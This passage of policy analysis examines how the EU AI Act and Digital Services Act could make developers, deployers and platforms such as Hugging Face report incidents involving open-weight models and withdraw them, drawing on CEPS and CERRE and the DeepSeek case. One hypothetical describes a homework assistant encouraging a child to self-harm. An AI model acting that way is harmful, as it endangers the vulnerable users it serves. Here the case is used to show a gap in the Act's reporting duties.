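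CEPS cites DeepSeek as a warning. After the company launched its app in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations and Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights. The example shows how hard it is to stop supply, but it didn't test the AI Act, because the Italian authority was enforcing data-protection law against an app and the Commission's powers over models didn't yet exist.

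EuroProspects reports that 88% of the Chinese open-source models it reviewed are accessible in the EU, but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. Most of those models are probably too small to trigger incident-reporting duties, so the figures are stronger evidence of wide availability than of a failure to report.

If a foreign developer refuses to withdraw a model, the Commission would next approach the sites that distribute it. Article 93 applies only to providers, so it doesn't cover these sites. The Commission could argue that a model still offered after a withdrawal request is illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which would oblige a site to deal with notices about it. Nobody has tested that argument, and it would be weaker for derivatives than for exact copies.

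### Who should bear the duties

The think tank CERRE (2025) identifies a gap in how the AI Act divides responsibility. The Act assigns duties to the parties with better access to information, but serious incidents can occur in products that are not high-risk and use models without systemic risk. If a homework assistant built on a small open model encouraged a child to self-harm, neither the company selling it nor the model's developer would have to report the incident under Article 73 or Article 55. CERRE also notes that developers increasingly build models using other models' outputs, which does not fit well with the Act's assumption of an orderly supply chain.

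People who want developers to bear most of the duties point out that the developer chose to publish the weights and knew it couldn't take them back. It also knows best how it trained the model, and one report from it can cover a fault that affects thousands of products. If the duties fell mainly on the companies using the model, each might see only a single odd answer, so none would notice the pattern. Developers would also have less reason to test their models carefully before release.

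The argument for putting more of the burden on deployers and hosts is that they can act on a running copy, while the developer can only ask them to. Heavy duties on developers after release could also stop small laboratories from publishing weights without making existing copies any safer. But many deployers know little about the models they use, and a criminal running a private copy won't report anything.

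CEPS wants obligations for platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which it calls the chokepoint for distributing models. These platforms can remove a file from their sites even when its developer is in China and doesn't respond to requests. They can't evaluate every upload, though, and a platform that risked a fine for each mistake would probably delete many harmless models. CEPS acknowledges that files also spread through mirrors and torrents, which such rules would hardly affect.

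Giving each party a duty it can carry out would make more sense than making one party responsible for everything. The developer should keep the duty to report and investigate, because it can test whether the fault was in the original weights. Companies that run the model should have to tell the developer about serious incidents, which no current rule requires. Platforms could have a narrow duty to remove a particular file when an authority sends them its hash, with a deadline and a right to object. Platforms would not have to judge how dangerous a model is. The authority would have to justify each removal and send new notices as altered copies appeared.
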